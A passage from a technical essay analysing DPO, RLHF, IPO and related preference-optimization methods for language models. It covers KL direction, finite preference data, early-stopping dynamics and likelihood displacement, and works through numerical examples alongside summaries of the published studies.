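| 0.1 | 99.99% | (0,0,0) at 97% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | (0,0,0) at 99.6% |

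The filtered model is about as varied as 7.4 equally likely sequences, while the policy trained at β = 0.01 is about as varied as 1.04 such sequences. The policy's variety drops sharply between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but the target hardly changes over that range, so a narrower target cannot explain the drop. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference policies and found the same pattern.

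Fitting the filtered model by forward KL gives the opposite error. The best policy of the same limited form keeps much more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences are correct, barely more than before training. Dymetman considers the collapsed policy worse because it is further from the filtered model. A user who needs one correct answer would choose the collapsed policy, but someone sampling many answers to find different solutions might not.

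The limited policy class explains only part of the collapse. A policy of this form can be correct every time only if each middle token always appears with the same first and last token. It can therefore produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. The probability of the other six must fall to zero as β approaches zero, which is the loss the mode-seeking label predicts.

A policy that divides its probability among (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in their reference proportions is always correct, and its KL penalty is lower than that of a policy that always writes (0,0,0), so it scores higher at every β. The final collapse from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman found that gradient ascent still collapsed at small β when he gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, which let it represent the target exactly. Starting from a solution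 for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

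## When preference data are finite

Suppose the policy class contains the target and training finds a global minimum of the loss, but the dataset leaves out some responses or has only one or two comparisons of each pair. DPO and RLHF can then miss the target for reasons unrelated to the direction of a KL divergence.

### Responses that nobody compares

In the running example, suppose labellers compare only A with C, and A wins 73% of the time. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to C's, and it is lowest when that ratio is about 7.39. B and D can have any probability at no cost. These four policies all have the lowest possible loss, 0.582 per comparison:

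| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | RLHF objective J |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.705, 0.176, 0.095, 0.024 | 0.717 |
| B and D dropped | 0.881, 0, 0.119, 0 | 0.605 |
| Mostly B | 0.009, 0.990, 0.001, 0 | −0.116 |
| Mostly D | 0.009, 0, 0.001, 0.990 | −1.106 |

Dropping B, a good response, looks like a mode-seeking error, while giving 99% of the probability to D, a bad response that the target almost never produces, looks more like an extreme mass-covering error. Both policies have the same loss, so we can't infer from either error which divergence the loss minimizes.

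A reward model has the same freedom, as in the earlier case of unlinked pairs. If it happens to score B and D halfway between A and C, RLHF's target is (0.758, 0.070, 0.103, 0.070), which makes B and D equally likely although B is the better response.

The probabilities of B and D depend on how the model generalizes. If it treats A and B alike, and C and D alike, comparing A with C is enough for DPO to recover π* exactly. If it groups A with D instead, perhaps because both are long, B and D swap probabilities and D gets 17.6%.

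Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated a case in which generalization helps. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numerical features and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not among those 50.

### Fitting the data and still moving far from the reference policy

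Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can predict rewards accurately on average and still have an arbitrarily large KL(π_ref || π). Their construction uses one rare response with probability 1/n⁴ under the reference policy. Its implicit reward is too high by n, while every other implicit reward is correct. The mean squared error over responses from the reference policy is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which shrinks as n grows. But the policy multiplies the rare response's odds by an extra factor of e^(n/β), so the KL grows roughly like n/β.

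With n = 10, the rare response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the mean squared error is only 0.01. If all the true rewards are equal, the target is the reference policy. But at β = 0.5, the policy gives the rare response 99.998% of the probability. The policy is then far from the target in both directions, with KL(π_ref || π) about 10.8 and KL(π || π_ref) about 9.2.

Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO may never produce such a policy. The proof shows that the policy meets an accuracy condition, but not that training would produce it.

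This objection only partly holds when data are finite. In 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an 82% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the inflated policy has exactly the same loss as one that gives the response its correct implicit reward, so the inflated policy can be among the minimizers.

Training may not reach the policy that mostly answers D. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Starting from the reference policy, gradient descent on comparisons of A with C raises A's score and lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves the scores of B and D unchanged. It ends at (0.758, 0.070, 0.103, 0.070), where D has a probability of only 0.070.

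In another simulation, Song and colleagues did see unseen responses gain probability. There were 500 unrelated responses, and the 10,000 comparisons covered only half of them. Over 5,000 training steps, DPO raised the average probability of the other half. This would not happen with softmax scores, a uniform starting policy and plain gradient descent. The compared responses' scores would start equal and keep the same sum, so the total of their exponentials could not fall below its starting value, and the unseen responses could not gain probability. The rise must therefore depend on the starting policy, the parameterization or the optimizer. The simulation shows that DPO training can move probability to unseen responses, but not that it produces the extreme policy in the proof.

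### Why RLHF may need less coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), assuming that the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant C for every policy that training might return. In the running example, C is 10 because the rarest responses have a reference probability of 0.1. C can be far larger for a language model. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, a policy that always writes this response has a ratio of about 10^30.

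If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε, DPO falls short of the best J by at most a constant times C√ε. RLHF has a bound of the same form, but C only has to cover policies within a certain KL of the reference policy. When the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy always satisfies

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

This protection depends on the scores being limited. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail the same way as DPO if a reward model gave an unseen response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

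Even with a limit, RLHF can raise a response's probability from 2 in a billion to one half when scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded KL can still allow exponentially large probability ratios, so RLHF's constant may be large too. Both results are upper bounds on how badly a method can do, so they don't show that either method does that badly.

Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds the penalty KL(π || π_ref) to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own unlabelled responses. When only A and C are compared and the penalty is very small, HyPO's optimum is about (0.654, 0.129, 0.088, 0.129). The penalty rules out the policy that mostly answers D, but it provides no evidence that B is better than D.

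On a Reddit summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO's KL from the reference policy was 49, against 69 for DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. DPO therefore drifted further from the reference policy than it needed to, although it is derived from an objective that penalizes this KL.

### When one response wins every comparison

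Limited data also cause a problem for responses that do appear in the sample. If A wins every comparison with C, the loss on each comparison is −log σ(d), where d is the implicit reward gap. This loss falls from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.049 at a gap of 3 and keeps falling towards zero, so no finite gap minimizes it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the same holds for any pair in which labellers always prefer one response.

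One-sided samples are common even when labellers disagree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that labellers prefer 80% of the time. If it is compared three times, it wins all three about half the time. When it does, the best policy for that sample gives the other response zero probability, however large β is. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets commonly record just two responses per prompt. If that pair has only one label, the sample is always one-sided.

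DPO minimizes a forward KL between preference probabilities, and with one-sided data the labellers' probabilities are exactly 1 and 0. The policy therefore matches a distribution in which the second response never wins. This can look like mode-seeking, because the policy drops a response that the target keeps.

An unrestricted reward model has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits. This keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation and warns that DPO may converge to deterministic answers because it has no separate reward model.

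### IPO keeps the gap finite by changing the target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer one response. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself, which can never exceed 1. The loss for each comparison is

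( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

If A always wins, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 1/2. If A wins a fraction p of the comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of p − 1/2. The table gives the resulting odds of A to C, starting from even odds under the reference policy.

| Comparisons won by A | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.1155 |
|---|---|---|---|
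| 73% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 81 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 100% | No finite optimum | 2.7 to 1 | 76 to 1 |

IPO's target differs from π* even with unlimited data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with a new reward, the probability that a response beats a random one from the reference policy. In the running example, IPO's target at β = 0.5 is (0.491, 0.123, 0.309, 0.077), which gives good responses 61% of the probability, compared with 88% under π*. If IPO produces more varied answers than DPO at the same β, the difference in targets may be the reason.

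The last column removes this difference by setting IPO's β to 0.1155, which gives it the same target in this example as DPO at β = 0.5. IPO still has a finite optimum when A wins every time. But the optimal odds then rise quickly as β falls. At β = 0.01, a single one-sided comparison leads to odds of about 5 × 10^21 to 1.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting a gap of 1/2 for every pair, because this pushes too hard on close pairs and too little on clear ones. The criticism holds when each pair has one label, but with repeated labels IPO's best gap varies from zero for an even split to 1/2 for unanimous labels.

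IPO does not constrain the probabilities of responses missing from the preference data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique, but only among policies restricted to the compared responses, which they assume include everything the reference policy can produce. Song and colleagues drop that restriction and show that IPO fails in the same way as DPO. When the data cover two responses out of three, IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the third's probability undetermined.

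Another remedy is to clip each implicit reward to between −B and B, as Wills and colleagues do, so that no gap can exceed 2B. Their bound on how far the DPO loss on new comparisons can be above its minimum is a sum of terms for limited model capacity, violations of Bradley–Terry and finite data. A larger network reduces the capacity term but can increase the finite-data term. Part of the finite-data term also grows with B. With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, that part is about 0.06 for B = 1 and 0.27 for B = 5, compared with a loss of 0.69 at the start of training.

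The bound assumes that no response is certain to win under the true preferences, and Wills and colleagues leave open the case where one is. It also applies only to new comparisons drawn in the same way as the training data, so a policy that mostly answers D can score perfectly if every new comparison is between A and C.

### Reverse-KL training with a better forward-KL bound

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives bounds that favor reverse-KL training even when the error is measured by the forward KL, which heavily penalizes missing responses.

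The analysis starts from a different assumption about preferences. A labeller chooses y1 over y2 with probability

π*(y1|x)^γ / (π*(y1|x)^γ + π*(y2|x)^γ),

where π* is now an ideal language model and γ is a positive constant. DPO assumes that preferences depend on how much the target changes each response's probability relative to the reference policy. Here they depend on the target's probabilities alone, so the ideal model always favours the response that labellers usually prefer. In the running example with γ = 0.5, the ideal model is (0.440, 0.440, 0.060, 0.060), the same as DPO's target with a uniform reference policy.

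The framework compares three ways to learn this model from n labelled pairs. Preference maximum likelihood uses the DPO loss without the reference policy. Preference distillation first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to match its preference probabilities. Reverse-KL training also fits a reward model, but then minimizes the reverse KL to the distribution that the reward model implies, using the policy's own samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the forward KL from the ideal model to the trained policy is at most a constant times these values:

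| Method | Bound on KL(π* \|\| π) |
|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | (C_Π/γ²) log(N_Π/δ)/n |
| Preference distillation | (C_Π/γ²) log(N_Π/δ)/n |
| Reverse-KL training | log(N_Π/δ)/n + (C_R/γ²) log(N_R/δ)/n |

N_Π and N_R are the numbers of available policies and reward models. The coverage coefficients C_Π and C_R limit how much larger a squared reward error can be on the ideal model's responses than on the compared responses. C_Π applies to errors by any available policy, and C_R only to errors by the reward models.

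In the first two methods, the policy learns from the compared responses, so poor coverage multiplies the whole policy term, log(N_Π/δ). In reverse-KL training, only the reward model learns from them. Suppose log(N_Π/δ) is 1,000, log(N_R/δ) is 100, C_Π is 100, C_R is 20 and γ is 1. The bound is then 100,000/n for preference maximum likelihood and 3,000/n for reverse-KL training. If the reward models were as numerous and as hard to cover as the policies, reverse-KL training would have a slightly worse bound than the other methods.

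Like the usual analyses of DPO, the proofs assume that the policy class contains the target and that coverage is good enough. This coverage condition is weaker than Song and colleagues' global one, because it concerns average errors and can hold even when some probability ratios are infinite. However, the proofs also require every policy's log-probabilities, measured relative to their average over the compared responses, to stay within a fixed range. This requirement excludes the unbounded ratios that cause trouble for DPO. The constants hidden in the bounds can grow exponentially with the range's width.

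A larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, so the result does not show that RLHF outperforms DPO, although *Beyond RLHF* presents it as theoretical confirmation of this. The reverse-KL method also differs from standard RLHF because its target does not depend on the reference policy. In a small simulation, standard RLHF stopped approaching the ideal model as the data grew, even with the best β for each sample size. This is expected when the training objective has a different target from the one that generated the preferences.

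The language-model experiments compared the methods on the same summarization task. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, for models of two sizes.

| Method | Reward model | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | No | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8% | 83.9% |
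| RLHF | Yes | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Reverse-KL training | Yes | 73.0% | 84.0% |

Preference distillation minimizes a forward KL between preference probabilities, as DPO does, yet it performs about as well as reverse-KL training. The large performance gap is between methods with and without a reward model. The bounds do not predict this gap either, since they are the same for preference distillation and preference maximum likelihood.

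### How many comparisons each method needs

Shi and colleagues give an example in which DPO must have a large error, which an upper bound cannot show. A response in their example has two tokens, and the reward depends on d features of the first token, of which only k matter. A reward model can take advantage of the fact that only k features matter. In DPO, the policy's probability for the first token also depends on the possible continuations, which makes it depend on all d features.

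Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the reward gaps between compared responses. With n comparisons, their Theorem 10 gives

DPO: at least of order d/n,

reward learning: at most of order √(k log d / n).

The reward model reaches this rate with a penalty that favours using few features.

The bounds guarantee an advantage for reward learning only while √(k log d / n) is smaller than d/n. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

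n < d²/(k log d).

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constant factors, the threshold is about 14,500 comparisons.

| Comparisons | DPO, lower bound | Reward learning, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.186 |
| 5,000 | 0.200 | 0.118 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d, so the advantage holds from roughly 1,000 to 14,500 comparisons. Above that range, the bounds don't establish which method is better. They don't imply that DPO overtakes reward learning, because an ordinary reward model without the penalty also reaches an error of order d/n.

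Theorem 11 extends the result to the policies' values under the shared objective J. DPO's shortfall is at least of order d/n, and RLHF's is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4), each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If both factors are 1, RLHF's guaranteed advantage in the same example ends at about 2,400 comparisons.

Shi and colleagues simplify the problem by giving both methods the correct parameters for the second token. The reward model also receives the features that matter for continuations as inputs, while DPO has to learn their effect from comparisons. If DPO were given this effect in advance, it could penalize departures from it and match the reward model's rate. When the reward and the policy both depend on a single set of features for the whole response, Shi and colleagues find no difference in how much data the two methods need.

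They tested the prediction with GPT-2-large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. For each kind of label, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, with the same training settings. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the data shrank, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

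This result agrees with the theory, but the experiment doesn't show that the cause is a reward that depends on few features. Nobody knows d or k for real preferences, so we can't tell whether 9,000 comparisons is inside the window. The reward model's output layer also scored a whole response instead of predicting each token, and this alone could make ranking easier to learn. The experiment measured how well each model ranked responses, so it doesn't show which method would have produced the better or more varied policy.

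## When training stops before convergence

Two losses with the same optimum can produce different policies if training stops before reaching it, and developers often stop early to avoid overfitting or save computation. Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" to describe this behavior before convergence. They argue that minimizing the reverse KL quickly moves probability to a few good responses during training, even if the policy could match the target.

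### One gradient step in each direction

Let p be the current policy and q the target. Suppose each response j has its own adjustable logit f_j, and a softmax converts these logits into the probabilities p_j. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes each logit by −η times the slope of the loss with respect to that logit.

The forward KL, KL(q || p), depends on the logits only through

−(the sum over j of q_j f_j) + log(the sum over k of exp(f_k)).

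Its slope with respect to f_j is −q_j + p_j, so one step changes f_j by

η (q_j − p_j).

For the reverse KL, KL(p || q), we need to know how the probabilities respond to a logit. Raising f_j increases p_j at the rate p_j(1 − p_j) and decreases every other p_i at the rate p_i p_j. Applying these rates to the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i) gives a slope of p_j [log(p_j/q_j) − KL(p || q)], so one step changes f_j by

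η p_j [log(q_j/p_j) + KL(p || q)].

Tajwar and colleagues give these two updates in their Lemma 6.4. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same gradients for distillation, in which a small student model learns to copy a larger teacher, and shows that both vanish only at the target. The reverse KL gradient vanishes only if every bracket is zero, so log(p_j/q_j) must be the same for all responses. Since p and q both add up to 1, they must then be equal.

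Near the target, the two updates are almost the same. When p_j is close to q_j, log(q_j/p_j) is about (q_j − p_j)/p_j and KL(p || q) is negligible, so the reverse-KL update also becomes η(q_j − p_j). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves this for neural networks and a wide range of divergences, provided that both losses use the same sampling distribution. If a large β keeps the target close to the reference policy, stopping early should therefore give similar results with either direction of KL.

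When the policy is far from the target, the factor p_j makes a large difference. Suppose the target gives a response a probability of 0.45 but the policy gives it one in a million. With η = 1, one step on the forward KL raises the response's logit by 0.45. One step on the reverse KL raises it by about 0.000015 if KL(p || q) is 1.5. A reverse-KL run that stops too soon could leave this response missing, although the optimum includes it and the policy can represent it.

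### Two good responses with unequal starts

The following example is not from Tajwar and colleagues' paper. A prompt has three responses, with policy p = (0.20, 0.05, 0.75) and target q = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Responses 1 and 2 should end up equally likely, but response 1 starts out four times as likely as response 2. KL(p || q) is 1.239, and with η = 1 the first step changes the logits as follows:

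| Loss | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.65 |
| Reverse KL | 0.41 | 0.17 | −0.58 |

Both losses raise responses 1 and 2 and lower response 3. The forward KL gives response 2 the larger push because it is further below its target. The reverse KL gives response 1 the larger push, although this moves the odds between the two good responses further from the target of 1 to 1.

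Tajwar and colleagues' Theorem 6.5 describes three situations in which the updates differ. For an example of each, the table shows how much one step with η = 1 changes the log-odds of one response over another. The middle row is the example above. In the other two rows, a third response has the remaining probability.

| Policy probabilities | Target probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
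| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.24 |
| 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.01 and 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

In the top row, the two responses start with equal probability and the reverse KL separates them faster. This holds only if the policy gives them enough probability at the start. The proof requires each response's starting probability to exceed a threshold between the two targets, about 0.22 here. If both responses started at 0.10, the reverse KL would change the log-odds by 0.14, less than half as much as the forward KL.

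The middle row is the case closest to mode-seeking. Both responses have probabilities well below their targets, which are equal, and the reverse KL favours the response that is already more likely. Tajwar and colleagues summarize this case by saying that the reverse KL increases probability "only on a subset" of such responses, but the theorem proves only a difference in relative speed. In the example, the first reverse-KL step also raises the probability of response 2, from 0.050 to 0.076.

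In the bottom row, both responses are far too likely, and the reverse KL cuts the probability of the more common one more sharply relative to the other. This can help early in training, when the policy still often produces bad responses.

### DPO's first step depends on how pairs are sampled

DPO has the same starting policy and target if p is the reference policy, β = 1, and the rewards equal log(q/p), which are 0.81, 2.20 and −2.01. We assume unlimited preference data, with both responses in each pair sampled from p and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

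At the start, the policy implies a 50% chance for either response in every pair. Averaged over opponents drawn from p, response 1 actually wins 81.8% of the time, response 2 wins 92.4%, and response 3 wins 38.7%. A response has two places in a pair that it could fill, so the average first step changes its logit by

2 × (its reference probability) × (its winning probability − 0.5).

The three changes are about 0.13, 0.04 and −0.17. Response 2 has the higher win rate, but response 1 appears four times as often and its change is about three times as large. DPO therefore favours the more common good response at first, as the reverse KL does, even though Ji and colleagues link DPO to the forward KL in the limit of many responses per group.

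This resemblance comes from the sampling. If labellers compare each of the three pairs equally often, the first step is about (0.05, 0.26, −0.31), which favours response 2, as the forward KL does. The DPO loss and its optimum have not changed. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a related rule, in which a step increases the log-probability of a response that wins more often than the current policy implies.

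The direction of the first step may not last. With η = 1 and pairs again drawn from p, the odds of response 1 to response 2 rise for two steps under the reverse KL and for 12 under DPO before falling, whereas under the forward KL they fall from the start.

| Stage | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Odds of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200, 0.050, 0.750 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Forward KL, 3 steps | 0.465, 0.229, 0.306 | 2.0 to 1 |
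| Reverse KL, 2 steps | 0.568, 0.097, 0.336 | 5.9 to 1 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.547, 0.098, 0.356 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Target | 0.450, 0.450, 0.100 | 1 to 1 |

We can't infer from the number of steps which loss is faster in practice, because developers tune the learning rate for each loss. But the order of events matters, because a developer who stopped the DPO or reverse-KL run at this point would find that response 1 had overshot its target while response 2 was still rare. This looks like mode-seeking, but more training would remove it.

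The calculation gives each response its own logit. In a language model, responses share parameters, so a step on one response also changes others.

### What a push on rejected responses can prove

Tajwar and colleagues extend the mode-seeking label to DPO because of its negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the rejected response's probability. They state in Lemma 6.2 that for any model there is some dataset on which an update that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's widens the log-probability gap between the two at least as much as an update that only raises the preferred one's.

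In the proof, the preferred response is fixed and the rejected one varies over all candidates. If the rejected response is sampled from the current policy, the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero. Any harm to the preferred response from pushing down the rejected one therefore cancels on average, but the direct effect on the rejected response remains. So at least one choice of rejected response must widen the gap between the two.

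We can't tell from this whether a given preference dataset contains such pairs. It is also weak evidence about mode-seeking, because the gap between two responses does not determine the probabilities of the others. A policy could widen the gap while making both responses less likely and shifting probability to other responses.

In the stronger part of the lemma, lowering the probability of the rejected response makes the preferred one more likely. This requires the gradients of their log-probabilities to point in unrelated or opposing directions on average. The condition can fail even in the three-response example. After a step taken only to lower the probability of response 2, the log-probability of response 1 also falls, at a rate of 0.355, and that of response 3 rises at a rate of 0.195. All the freed probability goes to response 3, which already has 75%.

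Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down the probability of one softmax output always raises that of the most likely remaining output. If the distribution is already peaked, nearly all the others can fall. They call this the *squeezing effect*, and it is strongest when the rejected output was unlikely to begin with.

In the example, squeezing moves the policy the wrong way, because response 3 should fall to 10% under the target.

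### Tajwar and colleagues' experiments

Tajwar and colleagues tested whether negative gradients and on-policy sampling help in practice. On-policy sampling means training on responses the current policy has just produced. They started with a small artificial bandit problem in which a model writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and each token has a known reward. One of the two reward functions peaks at tokens the reference policy rarely produces, and the other peaks near its most common tokens.

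On a fixed dataset, IPO reached a better balance of reward and KL from the reference policy than two likelihood methods when the best tokens were rare. One weighted responses by their rewards, and the other, best-of-N, trained on the best of ten samples. Best-of-N closed its gap with IPO when it also used a negative gradient to lower the likelihood of the other nine samples. When the best tokens were common, methods with a negative gradient had a smaller advantage, and in a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO.

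The next tasks used language models and a reward for response length. Shorter responses were better in both Min Length and Skew Length, but in Skew Length, 95% of the preference data consisted of artificially shortened responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The table includes PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. The bandit column shows results for the harder reward, and the other columns give average response lengths. The methods in the first and last rows used IPO for the bandit and DPO for the length tasks.

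| Method | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy weighted likelihood | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On-policy DPO did best or tied for best on every task, which supports combining the two ingredients. But the results do not match what the direction of the KL would predict. PPO directly minimizes a reverse KL to the target, yet its average length on Min Length was 20.5, against 1.0 for offline DPO. PPO's result was very uncertain, though, with a reported spread of 25.4.

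In a third length task, Mode Length, the best responses were close to the average length of 203 tokens, and all the methods performed similarly. This agrees with the one-step formulas, since the reference policy starts near the target and the path training takes matters less.

Tajwar and colleagues then used preference data closer to what is used in real training. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, updating on fresher samples increased the reward of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO also increased reward more than fine-tuning on only the preferred responses, both on that benchmark and with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several models.

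These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training path because the methods can have different optima. Fine-tuning on preferred responses reproduces the distribution of winners, which can differ from π*. In the running example with responses A to D, that distribution is (0.492, 0.123, 0.308, 0.077) when both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Good responses get 62% of the probability under it, compared with 88% under π*, so DPO at β = 0.5 would earn more reward even if both methods converged.

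A similar problem affects on-policy weighted likelihood, which Tajwar and colleagues class with reinforcement learning as a reverse-KL method (Lemma 6.1). Each round weights samples from the current policy by exp(r/β), so an exact fit multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), before normalization. If the rewards stay fixed, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β). In the running example, the first round reaches π* and the second raises the share of good responses to 98%. Further training moves the policy past the target, which would look like progress if only reward were measured.

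### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues saw this with Pythia on AlpacaFarm, where both preferred and rejected responses became less likely. But with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely.

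A fall in the log-probability of preferred responses does not by itself show that training went wrong. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability over all responses is −KL(π_ref || π), which is negative for any policy that differs from π_ref. In the running example, moving to π* lowers the average log-probability of preferred responses by 0.20 and that of rejected responses by 0.66. The average for preferred responses falls because bad responses often win, either against other bad responses or because labellers sometimes choose them over good ones, and π* makes them much less likely.

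This helps explain why, in the bandit task, IPO raised the probability of the preferred responses in the training data when there were few prompts, but that probability fell when there were more. A policy can make a small set of sampled responses more likely by making responses outside it less likely. As the sample grows, its average must approach the population average, which has to fall for preferred and rejected responses taken together. UltraFeedback is different because its responses come from other models, so training can raise the probability of a good answer that the reference policy rarely writes.

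Tajwar and colleagues attribute the opposite trends on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback to model capacity and to how much the paired responses differ. The comparison changes the model, the data and the reference policy together, so it cannot separate these causes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also finds displacement on test data, so displacement is not limited to responses seen in training.

Ren and Sutherland tracked where the probability goes during DPO in Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They measured the log-probability of many other responses, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected ones, and all of them fell. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The total across positions rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data.

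This is direct evidence that the model's predictions became more peaked. It does not show that one complete answer became dominant, because each of these tokens follows the text of the preferred response rather than the model's own previous choice, so the tokens may not form a sensible sentence together.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that preference pairs from sources other than the current policy make squeezing worse, because the policy may consider the rejected response very unlikely. As a remedy, they tested fine-tuning on both preferred and rejected responses before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely at the start of DPO and weakened the later squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way before DPO, and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, its share rose from 47% to 60%.

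*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a related problem in vision-language models. Squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates well from the preferred response. The DPO loss on such a pair is small, but the remaining gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability can still harm the model.

### Why the softmax alone does not explain it

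The squeezing calculation used an update that lowers one response without raising another. DPO pushes the preferred response up as well as the rejected one down. With independent logits, a step on one pair moves the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so most of the side effects cancel. The log-probability of the preferred response changes at a rate proportional to 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. This rate is always positive, so displacement on a single pair of one-token responses has to come from the model's shared parameters.

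Razin and colleagues analyse this sharing. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token has its own list, called its unembedding, and the more closely the two lists match, the higher the token's logit. If training changes only the hidden embedding, a DPO step moves it in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

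Suppose, to simplify, that the unembeddings differ only along one axis, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = 1 along this axis, which changes the logits by 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. This raises No relative to Never, as the loss requires, but it also raises Yes relative to both.

Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models after training on one prompt with one-token responses. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 (averaged over ten runs), while variants of "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement can therefore be harmless or reverse the meaning of the answer.

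These experiments show that displacement doesn't require a large dataset or long responses. They also suggest that it doesn't require insufficient capacity, since a model of this size can easily learn one preference. But the loss compares only No with Never, so it doesn't specify how likely Yes should be. If the comparisons included Yes, more training could correct the error.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the hidden embeddings across each response, take the inner product of the preferred and rejected responses' sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Because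 the model and dataset were the same across subsets, this is better evidence that similarity causes the drop than the contrast between AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback is.

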